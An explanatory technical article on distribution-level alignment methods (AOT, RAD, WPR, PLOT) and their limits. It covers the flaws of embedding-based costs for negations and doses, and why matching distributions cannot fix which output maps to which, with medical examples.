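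During training with β = 1, DPO pushes about 1.8 times as hard on the failing pairs A and B as on C, while AOT pushes almost equally on all three matches. Of the three preferred answers, the right answer for B gets the weakest push from AOT because its matched gap is the largest.

DPO does not guarantee the rule either, because it penalizes pairs that violate the rule but does not exclude them. Even a pair with a positive gap may be unsafe, since the scores measure changes in probability relative to the reference model. If the reference model gave the dangerous answer 100 times as often as the safe one, a gap of 0.2 would still leave the dangerous answer 82 times as likely as the safe one.

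Scores are also hard to compare across prompts because they leave out a constant that depends on the prompt. This constant cancels when DPO subtracts two scores for the same prompt, but not when AOT matches answers to different prompts, so equal scores may correspond to unequal rewards.

Dominance is still a stronger condition than a higher average. Preferred scores of −0.9, 0 and 1.5 have a mean of 0.2, the same as the three preferred scores in the batch and well above the rejected mean of −0.03. But dominance fails because the lowest preferred score, −0.9, is below the lowest rejected score, −0.4. A method that compared only means would accept these scores.

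### The paired version

When the data come in pairs, AOT can also compute a margin for each prompt, log(π(preferred)/π(rejected)), which is positive if the model gives the preferred answer more often than the rejected one. It then trains the new model to make its distribution of margins dominate the reference model's.

This version compares each preferred answer with the rejected answer to the same prompt, but it still sorts the margins across prompts, so it can miss a decline on one prompt when others improve. Suppose the reference model has margins of −2, 0 and 1 on three prompts, and the new model has 1.1, 0.1 and −1. Sorted, the new margins are −1, 0.1 and 1.1, which are higher at every rank. On the third prompt, however, the margin has fallen from 1 to −1, so it now favours the rejected answer.

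### Results in 2024

Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of more than 60,000 prompts with one preferred and one rejected answer each. They compared AOT with DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. KTO also works without pairs. Their main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's own. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, along with scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

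| Method | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 51.1 | 51.8 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 48.7 | 53.9 |
| Merlinite-7B before training | 17.1 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

AOT won more comparisons than any other method tested. Both versions of AOT scored within 1.1 points of DPO on the two other benchmarks shown and four more, covering science questions, common sense and general knowledge.

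Melnyk and colleagues repeated the training four times to measure how much the results varied between runs, using a cheaper judge, Llama3-70B. Unpaired AOT averaged 48.1, paired AOT 46.8, IPO 45.7 and DPO 39.2, with standard deviations between 0.35 and 2.35. For this model, AOT's lead over DPO is much larger than the variation between runs, but paired AOT's lead over IPO is within it. The advantage also depended on the starting model. With the same judge, unpaired AOT beat DPO by 5.8 points on Starling-7B but by only 2.7 on Llama-3-8B.

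Larger batches improved the AlpacaEval score, which fits the theory, since larger samples give better quantile estimates. Memory limited the batches to 35 samples on each of eight processors. With 35 scores, each rank stands for almost 3% of the distribution. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a medical emergency, only about 3% of such batches will contain one, so comparing "all quantiles" does not reliably cover very rare cases in practice.

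The method takes little compute. Sorting a few dozen numbers takes almost no time, and a full training run took about an hour on eight H100 processors. Developers can switch to it easily because Hugging Face's TRL, a popular training library, includes it. The library's documentation page *DPO Trainer* lists both versions as loss options.

For unpaired data, Melnyk and colleagues compared AOT only with KTO. On the HelpSteer dataset, the two methods scored within a point of each other on every benchmark. On BeaverTails, AOT scored 56.3 on TruthfulQA against KTO's 43.5, with small differences on the other benchmarks. Melnyk and colleagues labeled answers "preferred" or "rejected" by adding up each answer's ratings for qualities such as safety and helpfulness and splitting the totals at the median. A high helpfulness rating can therefore offset a low safety rating before any transport takes place.

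### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since found smaller gains. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B with 16 preference methods and evaluated the results on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. AOT won 28.55% of comparisons and DPO won 27.91%, compared with 22.92% for the starting model. AOT tied for sixth place. The methods ahead of it included a simple classifier-based method at 29.23% and Li and colleagues' own at 29.64%. They had tuned the shared training settings on DPO, which may have slightly disadvantaged the other methods.

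*Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (Yao, Yuan and Chen, 2025) tested a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters. AOT won 35.9% of comparisons, DPO 34.4% and the untrained model 32.9%. After correction for length, the untrained model came first with 16.4%, and both methods won 15.0%. The standard deviation is about 1.7 points, so neither set of win rates distinguishes AOT from DPO.

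AOT therefore looks like a reasonable alternative to DPO, but it has no consistent advantage when paired data is available. It is more clearly useful when the data is unpaired. These win rates don't measure whether a model kept its variety or its rare answers.

### Dominance for harm scores

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, applied stochastic dominance to safety. They started from Safe RLHF, an earlier method that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximizes helpfulness while capping the average harm score. The average can stay under the cap even when a few answers are very harmful. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), instead compares the whole distribution of harm scores with the reference model's. While AOT scores a fixed set of answers from a dataset, RAD samples answers from the model during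 training, so it scores what the model currently produces.

RAD enforces a constraint weaker than dominance. It averages the reductions in harm score over all quantiles, counting any increase as zero, and requires the average to reach a set amount. Suppose the reference model has harm scores of 0, 2 and 4 at three equally weighted quantiles, and the new model has −3, 0 and 9. The reductions are 3, 2 and 0, an average of 1.67, so the model passes if the requirement is 1. Yet its average harm is unchanged and its worst answers are more than twice as bad. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not by itself certify dominance, but report that such deterioration typically approaches zero as training converges.

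RAD also lets developers weight the quantiles, for example by counting only the most harmful answers. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the harm model classified 93% of answers as safe after Safe RLHF, 92% after RAD with equal weights and 97% after RAD with all the weight on the harmful tail. Only the tail weighting produced more safe answers than Safe RLHF, which caps the average harm score. However, the tail-weighted model had a higher average harm score than the Safe RLHF model and was less helpful according to the reward model.

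The harm model that judged these answers was also used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged a separate comparison on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. It rated the tail-weighted model's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

*OrderGrad* (2026) provides training gradients for any weighted average of sorted rewards, including the median, the lower tail and the best of several attempts, so developers can choose which part of the distribution to improve.

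### What a single number leaves out

All these methods reduce each answer to one score before comparing distributions, and different answers can have the same score. In the headache example, the reward model gave the painkiller answer 1 and gave both the water answer and the hospital warning 0.9. Suppose three models have all stopped giving overdose advice.

| Model | Painkiller | Water | Hospital |
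|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.35 |

Each model earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.65 and 0.9 with probability 0.35. Their score distributions are identical, so the Wasserstein distance between any two of them is 0. But model 2 never warns anyone about an emergency, and model 3 sends a third of users to hospital. With the wording-based ground costs used earlier, model 1's output distribution is 0.15 from model 2's and 0.90 from model 3's.

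A model can also lose diversity without changing its distribution of reward scores. A model that repeats one answer with a reward of 0.9 has the same score distribution as a model that gives a hundred different answers, each with that reward.

Another limitation of AOT's score is that the method evaluates it only on answers in the dataset. If the data contain no hospital warning, the loss does not directly measure whether the model still gives one. Dominance can also hold while every preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected ones fall further. With preferred scores of −2 and rejected scores of −3, the preferred answers have kept only 14% of their original probability. The rest has gone to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has rated. DPO has the same weakness, and Li and colleagues list a DPO variant with an added term to limit such drops.

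Developers can keep more information by comparing more than one number. Sliced optimal transport, the subject of Nguyen's monograph, projects vectors representing the outputs onto many directions and solves a sorting problem for each direction. With enough directions, it distinguishes two different distributions. Zhu and colleagues compare next-token distributions, which also preserves the identity of each word. Their target distribution can come from a reward model or from differences in word frequency between preferred and rejected answers.

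## Choosing a cost that tracks meaning

A transport method that compares next-token distributions needs a ground cost between words, and a poor choice can hide dangerous changes. Under the wording-based costs in the headache example, for instance, the overdose advice is close to the painkiller advice.

Suppose training moves an amount m of probability from output x to output y and changes nothing else. One coupling moves only that mass, so the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is at most m × c(x, y), where c is the ground cost. If c(x, y) is close to zero, so is the distance, even if x would save a patient and y would kill one. A small distance therefore shows that meaning was preserved only to the extent that the ground cost measures differences in meaning. Developers can base the cost on token vectors, sentence embeddings, or judgements about how much it matters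 to replace one output with another.

### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

Na and colleagues presented Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR) at ICLR 2026. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. WPR keeps the RLHF reward but replaces the KL penalty with one based on optimal transport. At each position in an answer, it computes the transport cost between the next-token distributions of the new model and the reference model, given the same preceding text. The penalty is the sum of these costs multiplied by β. The ground cost C between two tokens is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the reference model's input.

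Solving this problem exactly at every position would take too long, so Na and colleagues use entropic regularization, which blurs the coupling slightly. With p for the new model's distribution and q for the reference model's, they look for the coupling P that minimizes

Σ P_ij C_ij + (1/λ) Σ P_ij (log P_ij − 1),

with λ = 100. This problem has a dual form, which replaces the coupling with two lists of prices. Each token i has a price φ_i on the new model's side and a price ψ_i on the reference model's side, and the best coupling is P_ij = exp(λ(φ_i + ψ_j − C_ij)).

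The price φ_i is the rate at which the transport cost rises when the new model gives token i more probability. When the model samples token i during training, the algorithm subtracts βφ_i from the reward, where ordinary RLHF would subtract β log(p_i/q_i). Standard reinforcement learning software can use this penalty without other changes. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the prices as follows:

1. Before training, compute K_ij = exp(−λC_ij) for pairs of tokens.
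2. At each position, start with u and v as lists of ones.
3. Set u_i = p_i / Σ_j K_ij v_j, which makes the rows of the coupling add up to the new model's probabilities.
4. Set v_j = q_j / Σ_i K_ij u_i, which makes the columns add up to the reference model's probabilities.
5. Repeat the last two steps, up to 10 times for the summarization task and 50 times for dialogue.
6. Set φ_i = (1/λ) log u_i.

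The paper prints the last formula with a minus sign, but its derivation defines u_i as exp(λφ_i), which gives a plus sign. With the minus sign, training would reward the model for moving away from the reference. The penalties in the experiments had a correlation of 0.917 with the KL penalties, which suggests that the training code had the right sign.

A full table K would have an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Na and colleagues keep only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and treat the others as infinitely far away. At each position, they also keep only each model's 128 most probable tokens, plus the sampled token, and pool the remaining probability into one placeholder. With this truncation, WPR adds 2.5% to training time and raises peak memory from 64 to 79 gigabytes. The pooling erases differences among less probable tokens, which matters for rare behaviours.

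### Where the dual equality fails

Na and colleagues state a theorem that the WPR objective equals the expected reward minus the φ penalties, up to a constant that does not depend on the new model. This equality does not hold. At the best prices, the regularized transport cost is

W = Σ φ_i p_i + Σ ψ_j q_j − 1/λ.

The proof treats the second sum as a constant. The reference probabilities q_j are fixed, but the dual variables ψ_j are optimized together with φ and change whenever p changes.

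The gradient is still correct for a single choice of token. The dual potentials already maximize the dual objective, so a small change in them has no first-order effect on W. The derivative of W with respect to p_i is therefore φ_i, up to a constant shared by all tokens. That constant has no effect because the probabilities add up to 1. Training that recomputes φ at every step, as WPR does, moves each next-token distribution in the right direction.

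Over a whole answer, even the gradient is only approximate. An early token affects the text that follows and therefore the later penalties. The algorithm penalizes the early token by the average later φ, Σ φ_i p_i, instead of the true later cost, W. The two differ by Σ ψ_j q_j, which varies from one text to another. Adding this sum to the penalty at each position would fix the problem, and the Sinkhorn step already computes the ψ values. KL does not have this problem because the average of log(p_i/q_i) under the new model is exactly the KL divergence.

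### Results of WPR

Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, to summarize Reddit posts and to answer users in dialogue. GPT-4o compared the outputs in pairs. The table shows the share of comparisons their model won against the supervised model (the reference model, before reinforcement learning) and against the model trained with the usual KL penalty.

| Penalty | Summaries, against supervised | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against supervised | Dialogue, against KL |
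|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL | 0.848 | – | 0.828 | – |
| Forward KL | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 |
| χ² divergence | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 |
| WPR | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 |

Each number comes from five rounds of 50 randomly drawn prompts. With 250 comparisons, the sampling error is about 0.03, so chance would not easily produce WPR's leads over KL on both tasks. The leads are smaller on other models. WPR won 0.560 of comparisons against KL on Qwen1.5-1.8B and 0.532 on Gemma-7B, and the Gemma-7B lead is within the sampling error. On 5,000 programming problems, a model trained with WPR solved 8.79% on the first attempt and one trained with KL solved 8.32%, a difference of about 24 problems.

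These results do not show that the meaning in the cost table caused the improvement. Total variation, which is transport with a cost of 1 between any two different tokens, did badly here, but WPR also differs from that run in its smoothing and in how it computes the penalty. A cleaner control, which Na and colleagues did not run, would shuffle the cost table so that every token had random neighbours, and change nothing else. When they replaced Gemma-2B's token vectors with those of the larger Gemma-7B, the win rate against KL on summaries fell from 0.608 to 0.556. They suggest that a model's own vectors suit it best.

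They also tested the link to meaning directly, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. If a penalty tracks meaning, it should be low when the new model's answer is similar to the reference model's. For summaries, the correlation between similarity and a low penalty was 0.216 for WPR and 0.173 for KL. For dialogue, it was 0.175 for WPR and 0.017 for KL. WPR had the higher correlation both times, but even 0.216 accounts for less than 5% of the variation. BERTScore, like WPR, compares word vectors, so the two may miss the same distinctions.

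Na and colleagues also measured the average distance between the vectors of the ten most probable next tokens at each position. On summaries, it was 3.59 after WPR and 3.78 after KL. They call the smaller distance greater semantic coherence, but it could equally mean less variety, since "cat", "kitten" and "cats" are closer together than "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" and give the model fewer different ways to continue.

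### PLOT

Zhu and colleagues' *PLOT* method adds a transport term to an existing training method such as DPO. The term compares the model's next-token distribution with a target distribution over the vocabulary. To build the target, *PLOT* subtracts each token's frequency in the rejected answers from its frequency in the preferred ones. It then shifts all the differences up so that the lowest is zero, and rescales them to sum to 1.

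The shift makes the target nearly uniform. The differences sum to zero over the n tokens of the vocabulary, so a token with difference d has probability (1/n)(1 + d/|d_min|), where d_min is the lowest difference. Any token equally frequent in both sets, including every token that appears in neither, gets exactly 1/n. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a model that matched this target exactly would write gibberish.

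*PLOT* does not require an exact match, because its ground cost between two tokens is the difference between the lengths of their vectors, not the distance between the vectors. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions, but both have length 5, so replacing one with the other has zero cost. Using only lengths puts all tokens on a line, where sorting solves the transport problem. Training takes only 2.67% longer than with DPO. Two distributions with no word in common can be at distance zero under this cost, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as rich in semantic information.

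Zhu and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 preference examples, using four training methods with and without *PLOT*. They then used six kinds of attack to try to get harmful answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench. The attacks succeeded less often with *PLOT* in all 72 combinations of model, training method and attack. For Llama-3.2-3B with DPO, they also tested a version that set the cost between any two different tokens to 1. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for three of the six kinds.

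| Training | Prompts written by another model | Prompts refined from examples | Optimized suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.46 | 25.75 | 30.08 |
| DPO and *PLOT*, 0/1 cost | 4.91 | 17.83 | 27.25 |
| DPO and *PLOT*, vector lengths | 4.39 | 16.92 | 26.83 |

The 0/1 cost produces almost 90% of the improvement in each column, so token vectors contribute little. Zhu and colleagues also replaced transport with other measures. Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a smaller improvement, and KL produced infinite values, which they attribute to the tiny probabilities in a large vocabulary. The target can also cause infinite values, because the shift gives the most rejected token a probability of exactly zero.

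The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 17.9% before training, 13.6% after DPO and 14.1% after DPO with *PLOT*. The difference between the last two is within the variation between runs. Zhu and colleagues observe that the model with *PLOT* refuses harmful requests more often, but they do not report how often it refuses harmless ones.

### What distances between token vectors measure

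A cost based on the full distance between vectors, as in WPR, distinguishes more tokens than one based on vector length, but not many more. *LLaCO* (2026) compared pairs of token embeddings in eight language models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In every model, at least 94.8% of pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, and more than 99.9% were between −0.2 and 0.2.

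For vectors of equal length, a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1 means a distance between 1.34 and 1.48 times that length. Nearly all replacements then have about the same cost, so transport distance captures little that total variation doesn't. WPR does not rescale the vectors, so differences in their lengths also change the cost somewhat, but these differences need not reflect meaning. The useful information is in the few close neighbours. *Representational Capacity* (2026) also found that most token vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, and that the exceptions are pairs with a real lexical or semantic relationship.

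Being opposites is one such relationship. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that "hot" and "cold" occur in the same kinds of sentence, so models that learn words from their contexts place them close together. Language models do represent the opposition in their internal activations. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which recognized pairs of antonyms with up to 98% accuracy and synonyms with up to 74%. A plain distance between input vectors does not use this information.

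In this invented example, a model is completing "The starting dose is … mg", and the correct dose is 5 mg. The reference model gives "5" a probability of 0.90, "five" 0.08 and "50" 0.02. The cost computed from the token vectors is 0.5 between "5" and "five" and 0.4 between "5" and "50". One new model moves 0.30 of the probability from "5" to "five", and another moves the same amount from "5" to "50".

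| Change | "5" | "five" | "50" | Transport cost | KL(new‖reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different spelling | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Tenfold overdose | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.64 |

The transport penalty is lower for the overdose than for the spelling. KL is almost twice as high for the overdose, but only because "50" was rare under the reference model. The higher KL protects against the overdose crudely and by accident, and a developer who replaces KL with an embedding-based transport penalty loses that protection.

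Negation causes a different problem for token costs. "Take this with alcohol" and "Do not take this with alcohol" have opposite meanings, and their first tokens are "Take" and "Do". The same pair of tokens begins "Take this with food" and "Do take this with food", which mean nearly the same thing. The cost table has only one entry for the pair, so it can't represent a reversal that depends on the words that follow.

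### Embeddings of whole sentences

An embedding of a complete answer includes the context that token costs leave out. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, by Su, Zhang and colleagues, already uses embedding-based rewards to extend models to new languages. A transport method could sample answers from the old and new models and use 1 minus the cosine of their embeddings as the ground cost. The embedding model determines whether answers with similar meanings get a low cost, and recent measurements are discouraging.

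Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a deployed check meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed in meaning. The check raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 of the meaning-changing rewrites Frias gave it. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness, and still scored 0.96. The worst results came from rewrites that changed quantities or weakened "must" to "should". In about 93% of comparisons on one set of texts, a rewrite with the wrong quantity scored as more similar to the original than a faithful rewrite did.

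Frias attributes much of this to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually changes one or two words, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of them, so a measure that responds to wording ranks the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models ranked the paraphrase as closer 79% to 90% of the time. Some embeddings therefore encode the difference in meaning. However, the tests used only ten pairs of texts per condition, and the outputs of two real models will not be matched for shared words.

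Other studies found similar failures with larger samples or other kinds of text:

- In *Sentence Smith* (2025), replacing a word with its antonym left the sentence at least as close to the original as a paraphrase in 31% of cases. For negation the figure was 29%, and for swapping who did what to whom it was 21%.
- *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "No evidence of tumour" with "Evidence of tumour" under three embedding models and got cosines from 0.80 to 0.96.
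- Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, expected antonyms and negations to move sentence embeddings a long way, and found no model in which they did.
- Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, used embeddings to search for biomedical evidence that contradicts a claim. Their more elaborate embedding searches scored 0.023, where 1 would mean that the right document always came first.

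*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well embeddings capture numbers, using 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. Across 13 embedding models, the question's embedding was closer to the correct answer's 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built from large language models scored 56%, and older ones scored 51%. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), sentences that gave different concentrations for a drug, such as 10, 20 and 50 nanomolar, had embeddings with cosine similarities above 0.97. A search by embedding found the right one among four such sentences 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

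### Repairing the cost

Developers can retrain the embedding model on the distinctions it misses. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences. From these they made 248,000 examples to train the model to move a sentence's embedding towards that of its hedged version and away from that of its negation. Before this training, their embedding model gave "Global warming is real" a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Afterwards the cosines were 0.39 and 0.85.

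On a search test where guessing gives 25%, the score rose from 8% to 41%, so the model still failed more than half the time. Its average over 56 ordinary tasks fell only slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1, but its score for retrieving documents fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Reweighting the components of existing embeddings takes less computation, but in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) it improved accuracy on negations and antonyms by only about 2.4% on average.

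Fixing how an embedding handles negation does not fix how it handles doses. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) trains embeddings for a single field, radiology reports, so that similarity reflects clinical agreement, including agreement on the side of the body, severity and measurements. Someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which attributes matter and how much, and the resulting embeddings are of little use for legal advice or tax forms.

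A developer can also keep the embedding and add explicit penalties to the cost. Suppose the reference model always tells a patient to take 5 mg, in the same words. One new model rewords every answer without changing the dose. Its answers have a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the original, so its transport cost is 0.15. A second model keeps the wording but says 50 mg in 5% of its answers. Those answers have a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the original, so the model's transport cost is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, a hundredth of the first model's, even though only the second model is dangerous.

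If the developer adds a penalty M whenever the dose differs, the second model's cost becomes 0.05 × (0.03 + M), which is larger than the first model's once M exceeds 2.97. If the wrong dose appeared in one answer in 10,000, M would have to exceed about 1,500. The developer also needs a program that extracts doses reliably and recognizes "five milligrams" and "half a 10 mg tablet" as the same amount. The penalty covers only the errors someone thought to list.

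Judged costs don't need such a list. People, or a language model in their place, read two answers to the same prompt and rate how bad it would be for the user to receive the second instead of the first. The rating can depend on the prompt and on the direction of the change, since giving a drug a doctor should withhold may be worse than withholding one the patient needs. If the two directions have different costs, the transport problem still has a solution, but the minimum total cost is no longer a distance.

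Having people rate every pair quickly becomes expensive, because 100 answers from each model make 10,000 pairs for a single prompt. A developer would have to collect ratings for a sample of pairs and train a model to predict the rest. The raters need to know the subject, since someone unfamiliar with a drug can't tell whether 50 mg is a typical dose or a lethal one. The trained model also needs testing on texts from other writers. One repair that Frias tried, which accounted for overlap in wording, was 75% accurate on one set of texts but only 53% accurate, little better than guessing, on another set written separately.

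Ratings of complete answers also do not fit WPR's token-by-token penalty. They are easier to use for comparing finished models, where a few hundred answers to the most dangerous prompts may be enough to detect a changed dose.

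## Choosing which old output becomes which new one

Suppose a company's support assistant is always rude, and half of its answers are false. The developers build an editor meant to make the answers polite and change nothing else. They train it on a set of rude answers and a separate set of polite ones. Half the answers in each set are true, and there is no record of which polite answer corresponds to which rude one.

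One editor changes the tone of each answer and leaves the facts alone. Another makes every rude answer polite but also turns true answers false and false answers true. Both produce polite answers of which half are true, which matches the target distribution exactly, so the KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance from the target are zero in both cases.

The two editors have different couplings, so when a customer asks where to return a parcel, one keeps the right address and the other replaces it with a wrong one. A ground cost that assigns a high cost to changed facts would favour the editor that keeps the address, but embedding-based costs often don't reflect such changes.

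The example does not depend on equal shares of true and false answers. If 70% of the answers are true both before and after, a coupling can still change the truth of 60% of all answers, by making every false answer true and an equal number of true answers false.

### Why matching distributions cannot identify the map

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, describe this ambiguity with measure-preserving automorphisms, which are continuous, one-to-one maps from the old outputs onto themselves that leave their distribution unchanged. Let m be such a map, and let g be the map that the developers want. Applying m first and then g gives the same distribution as applying g alone, but individual outputs end up in different places. In the support example, m exchanges the true rude answers with the false ones.

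The map m(x) = 2μ − x reflects a bell curve about its mean μ. It moves a value 3 above the mean to 3 below it, but leaves the curve as a whole unchanged. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) gives the example of a system that converts handwritten digits to printed ones, which can match the distribution of printed digits perfectly while turning a 7 into a 3.

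Measure-preserving automorphisms account for all the ambiguity among invertible maps. If g and h both carry the old distribution to the target, then applying h and then the inverse of g maps the old distribution to itself, so h is such an automorphism followed by g. Shrestha and colleagues note that these automorphisms exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions. The ambiguity remains even when both distributions are known perfectly, so more samples do not remove it.

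On a finite list of answers, a one-to-one exchange preserves the distribution only if it swaps answers of equal probability. The headache probabilities of 0.60, 0.28, 0.02 and 0.10 are all different, so no such exchange is possible. But a coupling can split one answer's probability among several new answers, and then the distributions alone do not determine which old output becomes which new one. The same ambiguity affects methods that match clusters of a model's internal activations, because a cluster's size does not determine where its members should go.

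In practice, systems trained on unpaired data often find sensible maps. *Generalization Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with WGANs* (Galanti, Benaim and Wolf, 2018) suggests that they succeed because they learn the simplest map that fits, and recommends using the smallest network that can match the target distribution. This would probably work for the support assistant, since an editor that changes only the tone needs no knowledge of the facts. But a network large enough to write fluent answers may also be large enough to swap one answer for another, which the objective does not forbid.

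### The smallest possible number of changed labels

When the old and new distributions contain different shares of true answers, some answers have to change from true to false or back, whatever the coupling. The minimum is easy to calculate. Give every output a label, such as "true" or "false", and take any set A of labels. Under any coupling,

P(old label in A) = P(old in A, new in A) + P(old in A, new not in A) ≤ P(new label in A) + P(labels differ).

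Rearranging gives

P(labels differ) ≥ P(old label in A) − P(new label in A).

This holds for every set A, and the largest value of the right-hand side is the total variation between the two label distributions. So every coupling changes the label in at least that share of cases. A coupling can reach this minimum by leaving each label unchanged in a share of all cases equal to the smaller of its old and new probabilities.

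If 50% of the rude answers are true and 80% of the polite target answers are true, at least 30% of answers must change from false to true. This minimum does not limit how many more can change. When the two shares are equal, the minimum is zero, but the swapping editor still changes every label.

### Brain scans that gain and lose tumours

In the classic demonstration, *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to convert one type of MRI brain scan (Flair) into another (T1), which shows the same anatomy with different contrast. A correct conversion changes the contrast and leaves any tumour in place.

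They had 1,700 synthetic image slices, half of them with tumours, and set 300 aside for testing. They then built training sets in which the share of T1 images with tumours ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They used three training methods at each of the 11 shares, producing 33 models. A classifier with 80% accuracy, standing in for a doctor, judged whether each converted test image showed a tumour.

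One of the methods, CycleGAN, learns from unpaired images. It trains a converter to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real T1 scans. For this method, half of the Flair images always had tumours while the target share varied, so the bound applies directly:

| Tumours in the target | Minimum share of scans whose label must change | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Every tumour disappears |
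| 30% | 20% | Two in five tumours disappear |
| 50% | 0% | Nothing has to change |
| 80% | 30% | Three in five healthy scans gain a tumour |
| 100% | 50% | Every healthy scan gains a tumour |

These minimums hold for a converter that matches the target exactly, and a trained network only comes close. As predicted, the classifier found tumours in more of the converted test images as the share of tumour images in the target rose. Models trained towards a tumour-free target removed tumours from scans of sick patients, and models trained towards an all-tumour target added them to scans of healthy brains.

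CycleGAN requires a second converter to turn each T1 image back into the original Flair image, which should stop the first converter from discarding information. This doesn't prevent a swap, because a swap is reversible. Cohen and colleagues also point out that the converted image can contain hidden information that the network uses to reconstruct the original.

The other two methods learned from pairs of images showing the same slice in both types, so the tumour share was the same in the source and the target, and the bound was zero. The method that minimized only the average pixel error preserved tumours best. It failed mainly when it was trained on data without tumours and then used to convert scans that had them. The other paired method, which also used a second network to score its output, gave more stable diagnoses than CycleGAN, but its pixel error still changed with the tumour share.

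A classifier that is wrong one time in five cannot give reliable counts, and Cohen and colleagues call their most extreme case a caricature. Still, the bound shows that a better network would not have solved the problem, because matching a tumour-free target more closely means removing more tumours. Cohen and colleagues advise against showing such images to doctors for diagnosis, but do not object to using them as extra training data for other systems.

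### A thousand people with headaches

Suppose the headache probabilities come from 1,000 conversations with people who describe different symptoms. The reference model recommends a painkiller to 600 of them, water to 280 and an overdose to 100, and it sends the 20 with signs of an emergency to hospital. The developers choose a target distribution of 0.70 for a painkiller, 0.28 for water, 0.02 for hospital and 0 for an overdose.

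The coupling that changes as few answers as possible replaces the 100 pieces of overdose advice with the painkiller answer and leaves the other 900 answers unchanged. It alters 10% of the answers, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. All 20 people who need the hospital warning still receive it.

Under the independent coupling, which is the product coupling introduced earlier, an answer stays the same with probability

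0.60 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.28 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.4988,

so about 50% of the answers change. There are still 20 hospital warnings on average, but each of the 20 people in danger has only a 2% chance of receiving one. On average, 14 of them hear that they should take a painkiller and between 5 and 6 that they should drink water. The probability that none of the 20 receives a warning is 0.98²⁰, or about two-thirds.

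An auditor who counts hospital warnings would see a 2% rate before and after the change under both couplings. The auditor would have to look at who received the warnings to notice the difference.

### One prompt or a pool of prompts

The independent coupling could do this damage because the developers matched the shares over a pool of conversations. If they had set a separate target for each prompt, a model that met every target could not have moved a warning from one person's conversation to another's. The exponential tilt is defined for each prompt, but the unpaired version of AOT pools its scores. Counting refusals or warnings over a whole test set also pools conversations.

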